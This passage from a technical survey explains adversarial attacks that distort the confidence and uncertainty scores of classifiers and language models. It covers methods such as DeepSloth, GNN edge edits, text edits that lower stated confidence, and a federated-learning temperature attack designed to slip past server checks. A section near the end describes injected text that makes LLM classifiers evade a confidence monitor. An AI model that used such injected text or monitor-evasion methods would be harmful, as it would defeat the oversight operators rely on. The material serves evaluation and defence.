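For SelectiveNet, the error rate among accepted inputs is the more useful figure. With VGG16, it rose from 0.67 per cent to 7.72 per cent under the direct attack and 8.29 per cent under the indirect one. The network misclassifies only 6.46 per cent of all images and accepts 77.8 per cent, so even if it accepted every error, the rate would be 6.46/0.778, or 8.30 per cent. The indirect attack therefore made the selector accept almost every error, whereas it had previously rejected about nine in ten. With ResNet18, the rate rose from 0.12 to 7.96 per cent, where the maximum possible was 7.98 per cent.

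Galil and El-Yaniv measured these rates at the clean coverage, so the figures do not show how many inputs an operator with a fixed threshold would accept.

### Lowering uncertainty whatever the label

Estimates that combine several predictions can separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when an image is too blurred to classify, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Ledda and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction and epistemic uncertainty by the variance between predictions. These measures can disagree. If five networks all assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two classes, the variance is zero, but the entropy is 0.67, almost the maximum of 0.69.

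Ledda and colleagues compare three attacks that lower the uncertainty without constraining the label. In the formulas, fₛ is the softmax output of the s-th of S passes (or networks), f̄ is the average of the S outputs, and δ is a change within the budget.

- The minimum variance attack makes the passes agree, by minimising (1/S) Σₛ ‖fₛ(x + δ)‖² − ‖f̄(x + δ)‖².
- The auto-target attack minimises −ln f̄_c(x + δ), where c is the likeliest wrong class.
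- The stabilizing attack minimises the same loss, but c is the class that is already likeliest, right or wrong.

An attacker who wants to lower the uncertainty needs a smaller budget when aiming at the class that is already most likely. The linear classifier from the first section has a margin of 3 for class A and an entropy of 0.19. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker who aims at A raises the margin to 5 and lowers the entropy to 0.04. An attacker who aims at B needs a budget of 0.04 to reach a margin of −5, where the entropy is also 0.04. On the way, the entropy rises to 0.69 at a margin of 0 and then falls. Ledda and colleagues observed this rise and fall in deep networks too. They therefore recommend keeping the altered image with the lowest uncertainty found so far, whereas a label attack would keep one that the classifier gets wrong.

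They ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 steps of PGD and L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. On networks with dropout, the stabilizing attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the other two. The minimum variance attack was weaker on entropy, as expected, because its loss is minimized whenever all the passes give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Neither of these two attacks reduced accuracy. The stabilizing attack therefore behaves much like an overconfidence attack, even though its objective doesn't require the label to stay the same.

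Ledda and colleagues found deep ensembles the least robust of the methods they compared. At 8/255, all the attacks cut an ensemble's variance to about 0.000001, compared with 0.0001 for a network trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resistant than a single network, but the two studies measured different things. Ledda and colleagues pushed every uncertainty down and recorded how low it went, which need not change how predictions rank by uncertainty. Galil and El-Yaniv measured that ranking, and their largest white-box budget was only about a sixth of 8/255. An ensemble also has a fixed set of members, so a white-box attacker can optimise against the exact networks that will process the input. With dropout, the attack has to work on random versions of the network that have not been drawn yet. Galil and El-Yaniv's results are more relevant to an operator who wants to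 rank predictions, and Ledda and colleagues' results to one who compares the variance with a fixed threshold.

The attacks extend to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Ledda and colleagues tested a network on photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection with a budget of 2/255. The minimum variance attack lowered the uncertainty overall but left it high along the edges of objects, where the prediction has to change abruptly from one class to another. They therefore devised an attack that removes the edges by pushing every pixel towards the same class c. It minimises

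−Σ_ω ln f(x + δ)_ω,c,

where ω runs over the pixels. The best choice for c is the commonest class in the original prediction, usually the background, because fewest pixels then have to change.

In the two published examples, this attack lowered both kinds of uncertainty at every pixel, so the network detected no objects and its output showed no uncertainty. Many labels change, so a person looking at the predicted outlines could notice, but a program that sends only uncertain images for human review would miss the attack. An attack that gave the pixels a wrong label changed a large part of the prediction but lowered the uncertainty less.

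### Distance from a class centre

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) learns a central point (centroid) for each class in the network's feature space. It assigns an input to the class with the nearest centroid and uses the input's distance from that centroid as the uncertainty.

An attacker who wants to lower the uncertainty moves the input's features towards a centroid, most easily the nearest one. There are no random passes to average over, so the attack is cheap. A label attack also lowers the uncertainty as a side effect, because an input that lands close to the wrong centroid looks like a certain member of that class. (Ledda and colleagues write the attack as minimising a kernel that stands for the distance. The usual radial kernel grows as the distance shrinks, so anyone who codes the attack has to check the sign.)

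In tests by Ledda and colleagues, small changes quickly spoiled DUQ's ability to reject unfamiliar images, but larger budgets did not destroy it completely. They suggest that unfamiliar images may start too far from any centroid. A simpler explanation is that the search took only ten steps of 0.001, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.01 (about 2.5/255) from where it started. Unless it started at a random point, it could not fully use any budget above 3/255.

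### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal still returns one of the ten when it receives a photograph of a lorry. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to catch such inputs. It computes a score S(x), accepts the input if S(x) is at least a threshold τ, and rejects it otherwise. The simplest score is the classifier's softmax confidence.

An attacker can raise the score of an unfamiliar input so that the system accepts it, or lower the score of a familiar one so that the system rejects it. In the first case, the attacker has no reason to preserve the predicted label, because every label the classifier could give is wrong. An accuracy check on familiar inputs would not detect this attack.

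*HALO* (2025) describes an attack on scores based on the softmax output. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and takes many small steps, moving the output away from the uniform distribution to make an input look familiar, or towards it to make the input look unfamiliar. The paper warns that testing with this attack may overestimate the robustness of scores that do not depend on how uniform the output is, such as the relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in feature space.

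The energy score, another common choice for OOD detection, can change while the softmax output stays the same. It is usually calculated as ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit of class k. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a score of 2.41. Adding 10 to each raises the score to 12.41 but leaves every softmax value unchanged. An attack optimized only against the softmax output isn't directed toward such a change, so an assessor has to attack the score the detector uses and can't safely default to the indirect route that worked so well against dropout.

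Some recent detectors make small changes to the input before scoring it. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces PRO, which searches near each input for the lowest score and uses that score instead of the original. The method assumes that familiar inputs have more stable scores. Suppose an attacker raises an unfamiliar input's score from 0.4 to 0.9. If PRO finds a nearby point that scores 0.5, it uses that score and undoes much of the attack. But if the attacker lowers a familiar input's score from 0.9 to 0.7, PRO can only lower it further. By contrast, an older method, ODIN, changes inputs to raise confidence.

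Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, point out that detectors of this kind resist attacks in one direction but not the other. Their own detector, ROSS, scores many noisy copies of the input, takes the median, and gives a bonus to inputs whose scores are high and stable. They report that it resists attacks in both directions and beats earlier methods by up to 40 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100). They attribute this partly to ROSS using no gradients. That alone is weak protection, because an attacker can average the gradient over noisy copies, just as attacks on dropout average over random passes. A fair test of any such detector would include attacks in both directions, with gradients averaged over the noise.

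### Dirichlet-based models

A Dirichlet-based model returns a positive number αₖ for each class instead of a single set of probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of these numbers. A larger α₀ indicates that the model has more evidence.

Outputs of (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both give the first class a confidence of 0.8, but the second has a tenth of the evidence. An attack could therefore change the uncertainty without changing the label or the confidence. Models of this type usually summarise uncertainty by the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is low when the evidence is strong.

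*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) found that such models fail at all three tasks tested: telling right predictions from wrong ones, detecting attacked inputs, and separating familiar data from unfamiliar. For the last task, the researchers used PGD to raise the differential entropy of familiar inputs or lower that of unfamiliar ones, without constraining the label.

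The table gives results from the first version of the work, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020). The models were trained on CIFAR-10 and had to separate its images from those in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Results are areas under the precision-recall curve, with 100 meaning that the score separates the two sets perfectly. The attacked columns use an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Model | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked |
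|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 28.9 | 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 21.7 | 34.6 |

At larger budgets, several figures level off at 15.4, which suggests that the attack completely reversed the ranking. PriorNet, the only one of the four trained with examples of unfamiliar data, did worst without an attack and no better under attack.

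When Kopetzki and colleagues attacked unfamiliar inputs in an experiment on sensor data, PostNet's score fell from 74.5 to 32.1 at a budget of 0.5, then rose to 99.4 at a budget of 4. The rise probably doesn't show robustness. An attacker with the larger budget could still use the smaller change, so the search must have overshot, and the lower score is the better estimate of PostNet's vulnerability.

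In the study, a label attack with a budget of 0.5 cut PostNet's score for picking out its correct predictions, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, from 98.7 to 7.8. This drop combines lost accuracy with a worse ranking, because the area also falls when there are fewer correct predictions to find, and the attack had made most predictions wrong.

### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over many sets of weights drawn from a probability distribution. The most exact method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), is practical only for small networks, so most systems use approximations such as MC dropout.

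Several groups had claimed that this averaging makes Bayesian networks inherently robust. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the published code behind such claims and found mistakes in the attacks. One group had reported that an HMC network kept 97 per cent accuracy on MNIST under PGD. Its attack averaged the gradients of the separate sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss on the average prediction, and very large logits had reduced many gradients to zero. Correcting these and other faults lowered the accuracy to 2.2 per cent.

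Feng and colleagues then mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and attacked only the unfamiliar ones, lowering their uncertainty. They measured average selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the inputs that remain after rejecting the most uncertain, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99 per cent. Every accepted unfamiliar image counts as an error, and random rejection would give 50 per cent.

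With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar, three approximate methods scored between 77.5 and 80.5 per cent before the attack and between 15.2 and 15.3 per cent after it. Feng and colleagues describe such results as close to a lower bound of 12.5 per cent, but that bound assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line as the rejection rate rises. If the system rejects a share r of all inputs, and all of them are familiar, the accuracy among the rest is (0.5 − r)/(1 − r), or zero once r reaches one half. The average over all rejection rates is

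0.5 − 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.153.

The attack did almost all the damage it could, since the system rejected nearly every familiar image before it rejected an unfamiliar one. Ledda and colleagues saw the same reversal when they mixed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and attacked dropout networks and ensembles with a budget of 8/255.

HMC was more robust, but its score on MNIST still fell from 83.9 to 47.2 per cent, slightly worse than rejecting at random. FGSM, already a weak test of labels, was also a weak test of uncertainty, since the three approximate methods still scored between 73.0 and 78.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 under this attack.

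### Networks that stop early when confident

A multi-exit network has extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers. If the confidence at one of these exits is high enough, the network returns that exit's prediction and skips the remaining layers, which saves time and energy on easy inputs. An attacker who lowers the confidence at every exit forces the network to run every layer.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, call their version of this attack DeepSloth. It uses PGD to minimise

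Σᵢ CE(Fᵢ(x + δ), u),

where Fᵢ is the output of the i-th early exit, CE is the cross-entropy and u is the uniform distribution. A uniform output has the lowest confidence and the highest entropy possible, so the attack works against networks that use either to decide when to stop.

Efficacy measures the damage. It is the area under a curve that shows what fraction of inputs has left the network by each fraction of its full computation. It is close to 1 if nearly all inputs leave very early and 0 if none do. For a VGG-16 network with 14 exits, trained on CIFAR-10, the DeepSloth attack lowered efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01 with an L∞ budget of 0.03. Ordinary label attacks do not have this effect. One that targeted all the exits raised efficacy to 0.85, because the exits became confident in wrong answers and the network stopped even sooner.

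DeepSloth also cut the network's accuracy from 88 to 13 per cent, which an operator would notice. Hong and colleagues therefore tried a target that gives the true class slightly more probability than the others. With ten classes, for example, a probability of 0.11 for the true class and just under 0.10 for each of the others gives the right label with almost no confidence. This version left accuracy at 81 per cent and efficacy at 0.02. An attacker without the true labels could favour the network's own prediction instead, which would make this nearly an underconfidence attack.

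The slowdown is greatest when the early and late layers run on different machines. Hong and colleagues split a network at its first exit, running the first part on a small device and the rest on a cloud server about 11 milliseconds away. On CIFAR-10, the device normally sent 5 per cent of images to the server, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it sent 96 per cent, and the delay rose to about 11 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the device sent 67 per cent even without an attack, so the delay rose only from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds. Each altered image took the attacker about 2 milliseconds to compute on a fast graphics processor, less than the delay it caused.

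Without access to the target, the attack is much weaker. Images built on a network trained for CIFAR-100 lowered the CIFAR-10 network's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63 and its accuracy from 88 to 83 per cent. A single perturbation added to every image lowered efficacy to 0.62 but accuracy to 65 per cent. Monitoring accuracy could easily catch the second attack, but the first would be harder to catch. Counting how many inputs leave at each exit would be a more direct check, and Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs pass the early exits unusually often.

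## Confidence attacks on graphs, text and language models

An attacker who perturbs an image can always take a smaller step if the label changes. Edits to links in a network or words in a sentence can't be made smaller, and a single edit may change the label.

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the accounts in a payment network, from their own features and those of their neighbours. Suppose a simplified GNN with two classes sets each node's margin to the average of its neighbours' margins. A node with three neighbours, each with a margin of 3, has a margin of 3 and a confidence of 0.95. Linking it to a node with a margin of −5 lowers the average to 1 and the confidence to 0.73. A second link of the same kind lowers the average to −0.2 and changes the label. To keep the label, the attacker can't reduce the step size, because a link can't be partly added,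 but can choose a different node to link to. If the second link goes to a node with a margin of −3.5 instead, the average is 0.1, the confidence is about 0.52, and the label stays the same.

The confidence of a node with many neighbours is harder to change, but an attacker can adjust it in smaller steps. With 30 neighbours instead of three, the first link would lower the confidence only from 0.95 to 0.94.

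### Choosing which links to change

Dang and colleagues attack GNNs by adding and removing edges. They change only edges that touch the target node, since a fraudster can send payments from one account but can't alter other people's transactions. In their example, a fraudster links an account to trusted ones until the system classifies it as legitimate with high confidence, or mixes the account's links so that its fraud score falls from 99 to 60 per cent, too low to trigger automatic action.

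A GNN receives the links as an adjacency matrix A, in which the entry for two nodes is 1 if they have a link and 0 if they don't. An attacker with white-box access computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry, as though the entries could take any value, and estimates the effect of changing one:

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ) × ΔAᵢⱼ,

where ΔAᵢⱼ is 1 for adding an edge and −1 for removing one. An existing label attack, the fast gradient attack (FGA), changes the edge with the best estimate and then recomputes the gradient. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from 0 to 1, so it can be badly wrong.

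Dang and colleagues first combined FGA with the underconfidence loss used on images, which closes the gap between the top two classes. Many attacks ended without changing the graph because altering the chosen edge would have changed the predicted label. Most of these failures were on nodes with a confidence of about 0.55.

### Lowering confidence without crossing the boundary

Dang and colleagues replace that loss with the Kullback-Leibler divergence described earlier,

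L = Σₖ pₖ ln(K pₖ),

where pₖ is the probability of class k and K the number of classes. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. In the new loss, the pull on each class depends on ln(K pₖ), which is 0.41, 0.18 and −1.20 here. The attack therefore pushes the top two classes down and the third up. (Dang and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that unlikely classes have little influence on the new loss, but in this example the unlikely class has the most.)

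Three further steps help to keep the label:

- **Reranking.** The attack estimates the gap between the top two classes after each possible change and multiplies the edge's estimated benefit by that gap. An edge with a benefit of 0.8 and a predicted gap of −0.1 scores −0.08, so it ranks below an edge with a benefit of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, which scores 0.10.
- **A recovery loss.** If a change does alter the label, the attack switches to −ln p for the original label until that label returns.
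- **Beam search.** The attack keeps the five best altered graphs at each stage instead of one, so a poor early choice doesn't end the search.

Two details of the published algorithm matter when reimplementing the method. The algorithm compares the current label with the true one, so on a misclassified node it would try to correct the mistake. It also returns the graph with the lowest probability for the original class, without finally checking that this class is still the most probable.

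In a test of 100 attacks, the full method succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.364 on average, while FGA succeeded 76 times and lowered it by 0.285. Random changes to the target's edges also succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.237, about two thirds as much as the full method. A random edge is a large change to a node with few neighbours, whereas random noise barely affects an image classifier. An assessor should therefore include random edits, which also take less time to compute, as a baseline.

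### Results by dataset and calibration method

Dang and colleagues tested a standard GNN after applying methods meant to calibrate it. The table shows ECE before and after the full underconfidence attack for three of these methods on four networks of scientific papers linked by citations. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, CaGCN spreads confidence along the links, and DCGC changes how much weight each link receives. The pre-attack values come from the companion experiment on overconfidence, so small differences mean little.

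| Dataset | Temperature scaling, clean | Attacked | CaGCN, clean | Attacked | DCGC, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.019 | 0.108 | 0.047 | 0.028 |
| CoraML | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| CiteSeer | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| PubMed | 0.055 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.055 | 0.065 |

DCGC resisted the attack best, perhaps because it can reduce the weight of a suspicious new edge. But a gradient attack can also fail because its gradients are poor. The result would be more convincing if random edge changes had also failed against DCGC.

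The ECE values after the attack look small beside those for image classifiers, but the two are probably not comparable. The highest value in the study was 0.162, yet confidence fell by 0.364 on average in the test of 100 attacks. If a calibrated classifier loses that much confidence and keeps its labels, its ordinary ECE must rise to about 0.36. The study probably measured the class-wise ECE used in its proofs, which compares probability with frequency for each class separately and then averages over the classes. With seven classes, moving 0.36 of probability from the predicted class to the others gives a class-wise value of about 2 × 0.36/7, or 0.10, which is close to the Cora results.

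The overconfidence attack was less consistent. Across five calibration methods and the same four datasets, it raised ECE in 13 of 20 cases, lowered it in six and left one unchanged. Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both attacks. This is right for underconfidence, where the worst ECE is the accuracy minus 1/K, with K the number of classes. Their formula for overconfidence can't be right, because it gives an ECE of 0.86 to a perfectly calibrated seven-class model that is always correct and fully confident. The proof counts correct predictions of one class as errors for the others. When every confidence is 1, the ordinary ECE equals the error rate, so more accurate models are less vulnerable to this attack.

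### Editing a text

An attacker who edits text, too, must change whole characters or words, and also has to preserve the meaning. *CERT-ED* (2024) describes attacks that rank the words or characters of a text by importance, then greedily change the most important ones until the classifier mislabels the text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* shows a sentence whose predicted topic changes when an attacker replaces a single letter.

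Most of this work aims to change the label, but the same search can lower confidence instead if it adopts the acceptance rule that Obadinma and colleagues use for images:

1. Remove each word in turn and record how far the confidence in the predicted label falls.
2. Starting with the word whose removal matters most, try replacements such as synonyms, or small changes to its spelling.
3. Discard any version whose meaning has drifted too far.
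4. Of the rest, keep the one with the lowest confidence that still has the original label, and move to the next word.

For a text of 40 words, ranking the words alone takes 40 queries. The budget is a maximum number of edits or a minimum similarity to the original, since ε has no direct equivalent for words. Attackers commonly measure similarity by using a separate network to turn each text into a vector, and they require the cosine of the angle between the two vectors to exceed a threshold. This check is imperfect because adding or removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning but barely change its vector. People should read a sample of the altered texts, because a classifier is working properly if it becomes less sure when the meaning becomes less clear.

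*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) adapts two label attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, to large language models (LLMs). TextFooler substitutes synonyms, while TextBugger also makes small spelling changes. The adapted versions rank words by their effect on the confidence the model states in its reply. Loosening the similarity threshold made the attacks only slightly more effective.

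### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a multiple-choice prompt asks for a single letter, the probability of the chosen letter works much like softmax confidence. A user can also prompt the model to state its confidence, but the reply is itself generated text and may not match the token probability. For example, a model might output B with a token probability of 0.97 and then generate a stated confidence of 70 per cent.

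Stated confidence usually comes in coarse steps. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers models ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9. A small shift in the underlying probabilities may leave the phrase unchanged or move it to the next one. But attackers can use stated confidence on any system that returns text, even one that hides its token probabilities.

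An assessor should record both scores where possible, because one can stay stable while the other changes. Obadinma and Zhu found that their attacks widened the disagreement between the two scores.

### How far stated confidence falls

Obadinma and Zhu mainly attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, using 200 questions from each of three collections: medical exam questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They obtained the model's confidence in four ways: directly with the answer, after it reasoned step by step, after it rated each step separately, and as an average over several attempts.

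The table gives average results for attacks on the question itself, with drops in percentage points. The random word edit attack swaps, removes or replaces words and keeps the changes that lower confidence.

| Model and attack | Mean drop in confidence | Questions with lower confidence | Mean drop on those | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two main models, adapted TextFooler | 5.8 | 29% | 18.5 | 22% | 35% |
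| Two main models, random word edits | 7.6 | 43% | 17.6 | 42% | 74% |
| Llama-3-70B, random word edits | 4.7 | 33% | 13.2 | 27% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, random word edits | 4.8 | 38% | 11.1 | 13% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, adapted TextBugger | 6.6 | 47% | 11.9 | 25% | 58% |

The largest drops in average confidence were about 30 points, but most were much smaller. Confidence fell most easily when the model rated each step separately, and this method also gave low confidence without an attack. The tested models are several generations old, so newer ones may respond differently.

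These attacks are label-indifferent, and the search often changed the answer on more questions than it lowered confidence on. When Llama-3-8B gave its confidence directly on the misconception questions, random word edits lowered it on 38 of 200 questions and changed about 123 answers, a count inferred from the published percentages. An accuracy check would probably have detected these changes. A change in confidence is also hard to interpret when the answer changes, because 90 per cent confidence in A and 70 per cent confidence in B refer to different claims.

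The study's claim that attacks changed up to 100 per cent of correct answers needs care. One such figure comes from Llama-3-8B answering the misconception questions with step-by-step reasoning. Judging by the percentages in that row, the model answered only seven of 200 questions correctly, compared with 126 when it answered directly. A drop this large probably means that the scoring program failed to extract answers from the longer replies. If so, some of the recorded changes may be in the format of the replies rather than in the answers.

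Another test separates the effect on confidence from the effect on answers more clearly. Obadinma and Zhu used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates, to find additions to the system prompt that lower confidence across many questions. On GPT-3.5, a version with natural wording lowered mean confidence by 6.7 points and changed 6.5 per cent of correct answers. Random words about confidence lowered it by only 0.8 points and changed 5.9 per cent. Optimising the wording therefore lowered confidence further with almost no extra effect on correct answers. On Llama-3-8B, the random words alone changed 45 per cent of correct answers, so optimisation explains little of the change there.

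Resistance to these attacks isn't always a good sign. When Obadinma and Zhu removed the words of a question one by one, average stated confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value even with most of the question gone, while the answers changed more and more often. A score that hardly reacts to the loss of the question gives the user little information about whether the answer is right.

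Asking for confidence can also affect the answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested whether models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B and Mistral 7B, keep their answers during a persuasive conversation. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, they resisted persuasion less well when they also had to give a confidence score. An assessor can reduce this problem by getting the final answer before asking for confidence in a second query, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* does. However, Obadinma and Zhu found that using separate queries did little to protect the confidence scores from attack.

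### Keeping a whole answer fixed

Khanmohammadi and colleagues did enforce an unchanged answer in attacks on models that answer questions about images. The attacker changes the image, so small steps are possible again, but the output is a sequence of tokens. During the search, each answer token's logit must exceed that of its closest rival by a set margin. The researchers then save the image as an 8-bit file, generate the answer again, and reject the result if any token differs.

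The experiments covered InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B on three sets of questions. The seven confidence scores included token probability and the outputs of probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Before the attack, the median failure AUROC for each model and question set was between 0.72 and 0.83. An attacker who knew which answers were right reduced it to 0.09 or less in all 12 combinations, so wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than right ones.

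Attackers without that knowledge can instead lower the model's confidence where it is high and raise it where it is low. For the two scores on which the researchers tested this attack, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in all 12 combinations, which means the ranking was worse than chance, though not completely reversed.

Preserving the answer fixes only the most likely token at each position, so the other probabilities can still change. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore repeated the attack while keeping all next-token probabilities close to their clean values (within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.2), and it kept 62 per cent of its effect. A monitor that checks for unusual token probabilities could thus miss much of the damage to a confidence score read from inside the model. The main results do not cover stated confidence.

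### Injected text and current models

In prompt injection, someone who writes part of a model's input inserts text that tells the model what to answer. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on five systems that sort news articles into four topics and return a probability for each topic. The researchers reached three of the systems, gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, through a provider's interface. The attacks aim for a wrong topic, so they are prediction-targeted, but they also show how inserted text can control the probability given to that topic.

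A monitor flagged articles whose top probability fell below a threshold, which was set to flag at most 5 per cent of a separate set of clean articles. When the attacker added a note falsely stating the article's topic, the monitor missed 51 to 70 per cent of the successful attacks on the three systems named above. When the attacker also added a sentence stating that the topic was certain, the monitor missed 99 to 100 per cent, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 16–50 per cent to 95–99 per cent. A version without a request for any particular probability got past the monitor just as well.

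This failure was hard to see from the AUROC. Most clean answers had a probability very close to 1, so the AUROC was still between 0.70 and 0.79 for the attacks that the monitor almost never caught. Suppose 90 of 100 clean answers have a confidence of 0.99, five have 0.75 and five have 0.60, while every attacked answer has 0.80. An attacked answer then has lower confidence than a clean one 90 per cent of the time. But a threshold that flags no more than five clean answers can't be above 0.75, so it flags none of the attacked answers.

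The same kind of text could instead name the label that the classifier already gives, making it an overconfidence attack. This would help someone whose article the system has mislabelled in their favour, but with too little confidence to act on the label. Yao and colleagues excluded cases where the attacker's target was already the predicted label, so their results do not show how well this would work. An assessor can test it by inserting text that supports each of the system's wrong answers and counting how many then pass the confidence threshold.

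## Attacks made during training

The attacks described so far alter the classifier's input, whether an image, a graph or a text. Someone who can influence training can instead change the classifier itself, so that it gives distorted confidence scores for unaltered inputs. A participant in shared training can submit a tampered update, the model's owner can train it to give low confidence scores for chosen people, and a supplier can plant examples in the training data.

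### A participant in shared training: the temperature scaling attack

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants, called clients. Each client trains it briefly on its own data and sends back the changes, which the server averages.

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning*, describe an attack in which a malicious client alters only two training settings. It divides the logits by a number τ, the temperature, before applying the softmax, and it multiplies the learning rate (the size of each training step) by τ. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class i is then

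(1/τ) × (pᵢ − yᵢ),

where pᵢ is the softmax probability at temperature τ, and yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The larger learning rate cancels the factor 1/τ, so the attacker's steps differ from honest ones only through pᵢ.

That difference is enough to distort the confidence. Suppose a training image has two possible classes and a margin of 3, which gives a confidence of 0.95. An honest client pushes each logit with a strength of 0.05, the gap between that confidence and 1. A malicious client using τ = 5 divides the margin by 5, which gives a scaled margin of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.65. Its push is therefore 0.35, about seven times stronger, and it keeps widening a margin that honest training would barely change. At τ = 0.2 the scaled margin is 15, so the push practically vanishes and margins stay small.

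Training divides the logits by τ, but the deployed model does not. If training at τ = 5 produced a confidence of 0.9, the actual logit margin would be 11, and the deployed model's confidence would be 0.99998. A training temperature above 1 thus produces overconfidence, and one below 1 produces underconfidence.

Lee and colleagues simulated 50 clients, 13 of them malicious. The server picked five clients at random in each of 100 rounds, so a round included 1.3 malicious clients on average. The table compares honest training (τ = 1) with an attack at τ = 5. The mean confidence is calculated from the published accuracy and signed ECE.

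| Dataset | Accuracy, honest | Attacked | Mean confidence, honest | Attacked | ECE, honest | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.5% | 96.1% | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 81.1% | 0.016 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.2% | 37.6% | 51.8% | 75.8% | 0.156 | 0.382 |

The headline result is a 145 per cent rise in calibration error on CIFAR-100 with accuracy changed by less than 2 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the model was wrong almost two times in three and badly overconfident before the attack, so few operators would rely on it. The CIFAR-10 model was well calibrated before the attack. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 763 per cent, although the absolute increase was only about half that on CIFAR-100. Percentage increases from a small baseline are not very informative here, and the rise in mean confidence is easier to interpret.

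An attack can also lower the ECE if it shifts confidence in the opposite direction to the model's existing error. On MNIST, a milder attack at τ = 2 lowered the ECE from 0.031 to 0.009 because the honest model was slightly underconfident. On CIFAR-100, an underconfidence attack at τ = 0.25 halved the ECE because the model was already overconfident.

### Why the server's checks miss it

Checking accuracy after every round does not reveal the attack, because the accuracy curves are almost the same at every temperature. This is because dividing every logit by the same temperature keeps their order, and the attacker, like an honest client, raises the logit of the right class and lowers the others.

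A server can also look for updates that point in an unusual direction. Lee and colleagues compared attacked updates with honest ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Their chart shows values between 0.90 and 0.99, although the text gives a minimum of 0.93. Two cruder attacks, which add noise to the update or shift the training labels, scored 0.31 or less. The adjusted learning rate is essential to hiding the attack. Without it, the attacker's update drifted away from the honest direction over successive steps, especially at τ = 0.2.

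These measurements are better evidence of stealth than the accompanying proof that attacked training converges like honest training. The proof treats the attacker's gradient as the honest one divided by τ, which leaves out the difference in probabilities that causes the damage. However, cosine similarity ignores an update's length. An attacker at τ = 5 pushes the model harder on examples it already gets right, so a check on length might still detect the attack.

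Rules that give suspicious updates less weight did not solve the problem. Two of them, FoolsGold and MultiKrum, reduced accuracy to below about 50 per cent and the confidence still shifted, probably because honest clients with unusual data also send unusual updates. FLTrust, which compares each update with one computed on trusted data, preserved accuracy better and reduced the overconfidence, but the model was still strongly underconfident when the attacker used a low temperature. Recalibrating the finished model on up to 500 held-out examples did not reliably restore its calibration either.

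The attacker faces limits. Temperatures above about 10 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the damage depends on how many clients are malicious. The signed ECE already differed from that of honest training when 10 per cent of clients were malicious, and it shifted by 18 or 19 percentage points in either direction when 40 per cent were. Lee and colleagues concede that an attacker may have to break a phone's own protections to control its training software.

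### What the distortion does to a triage rule

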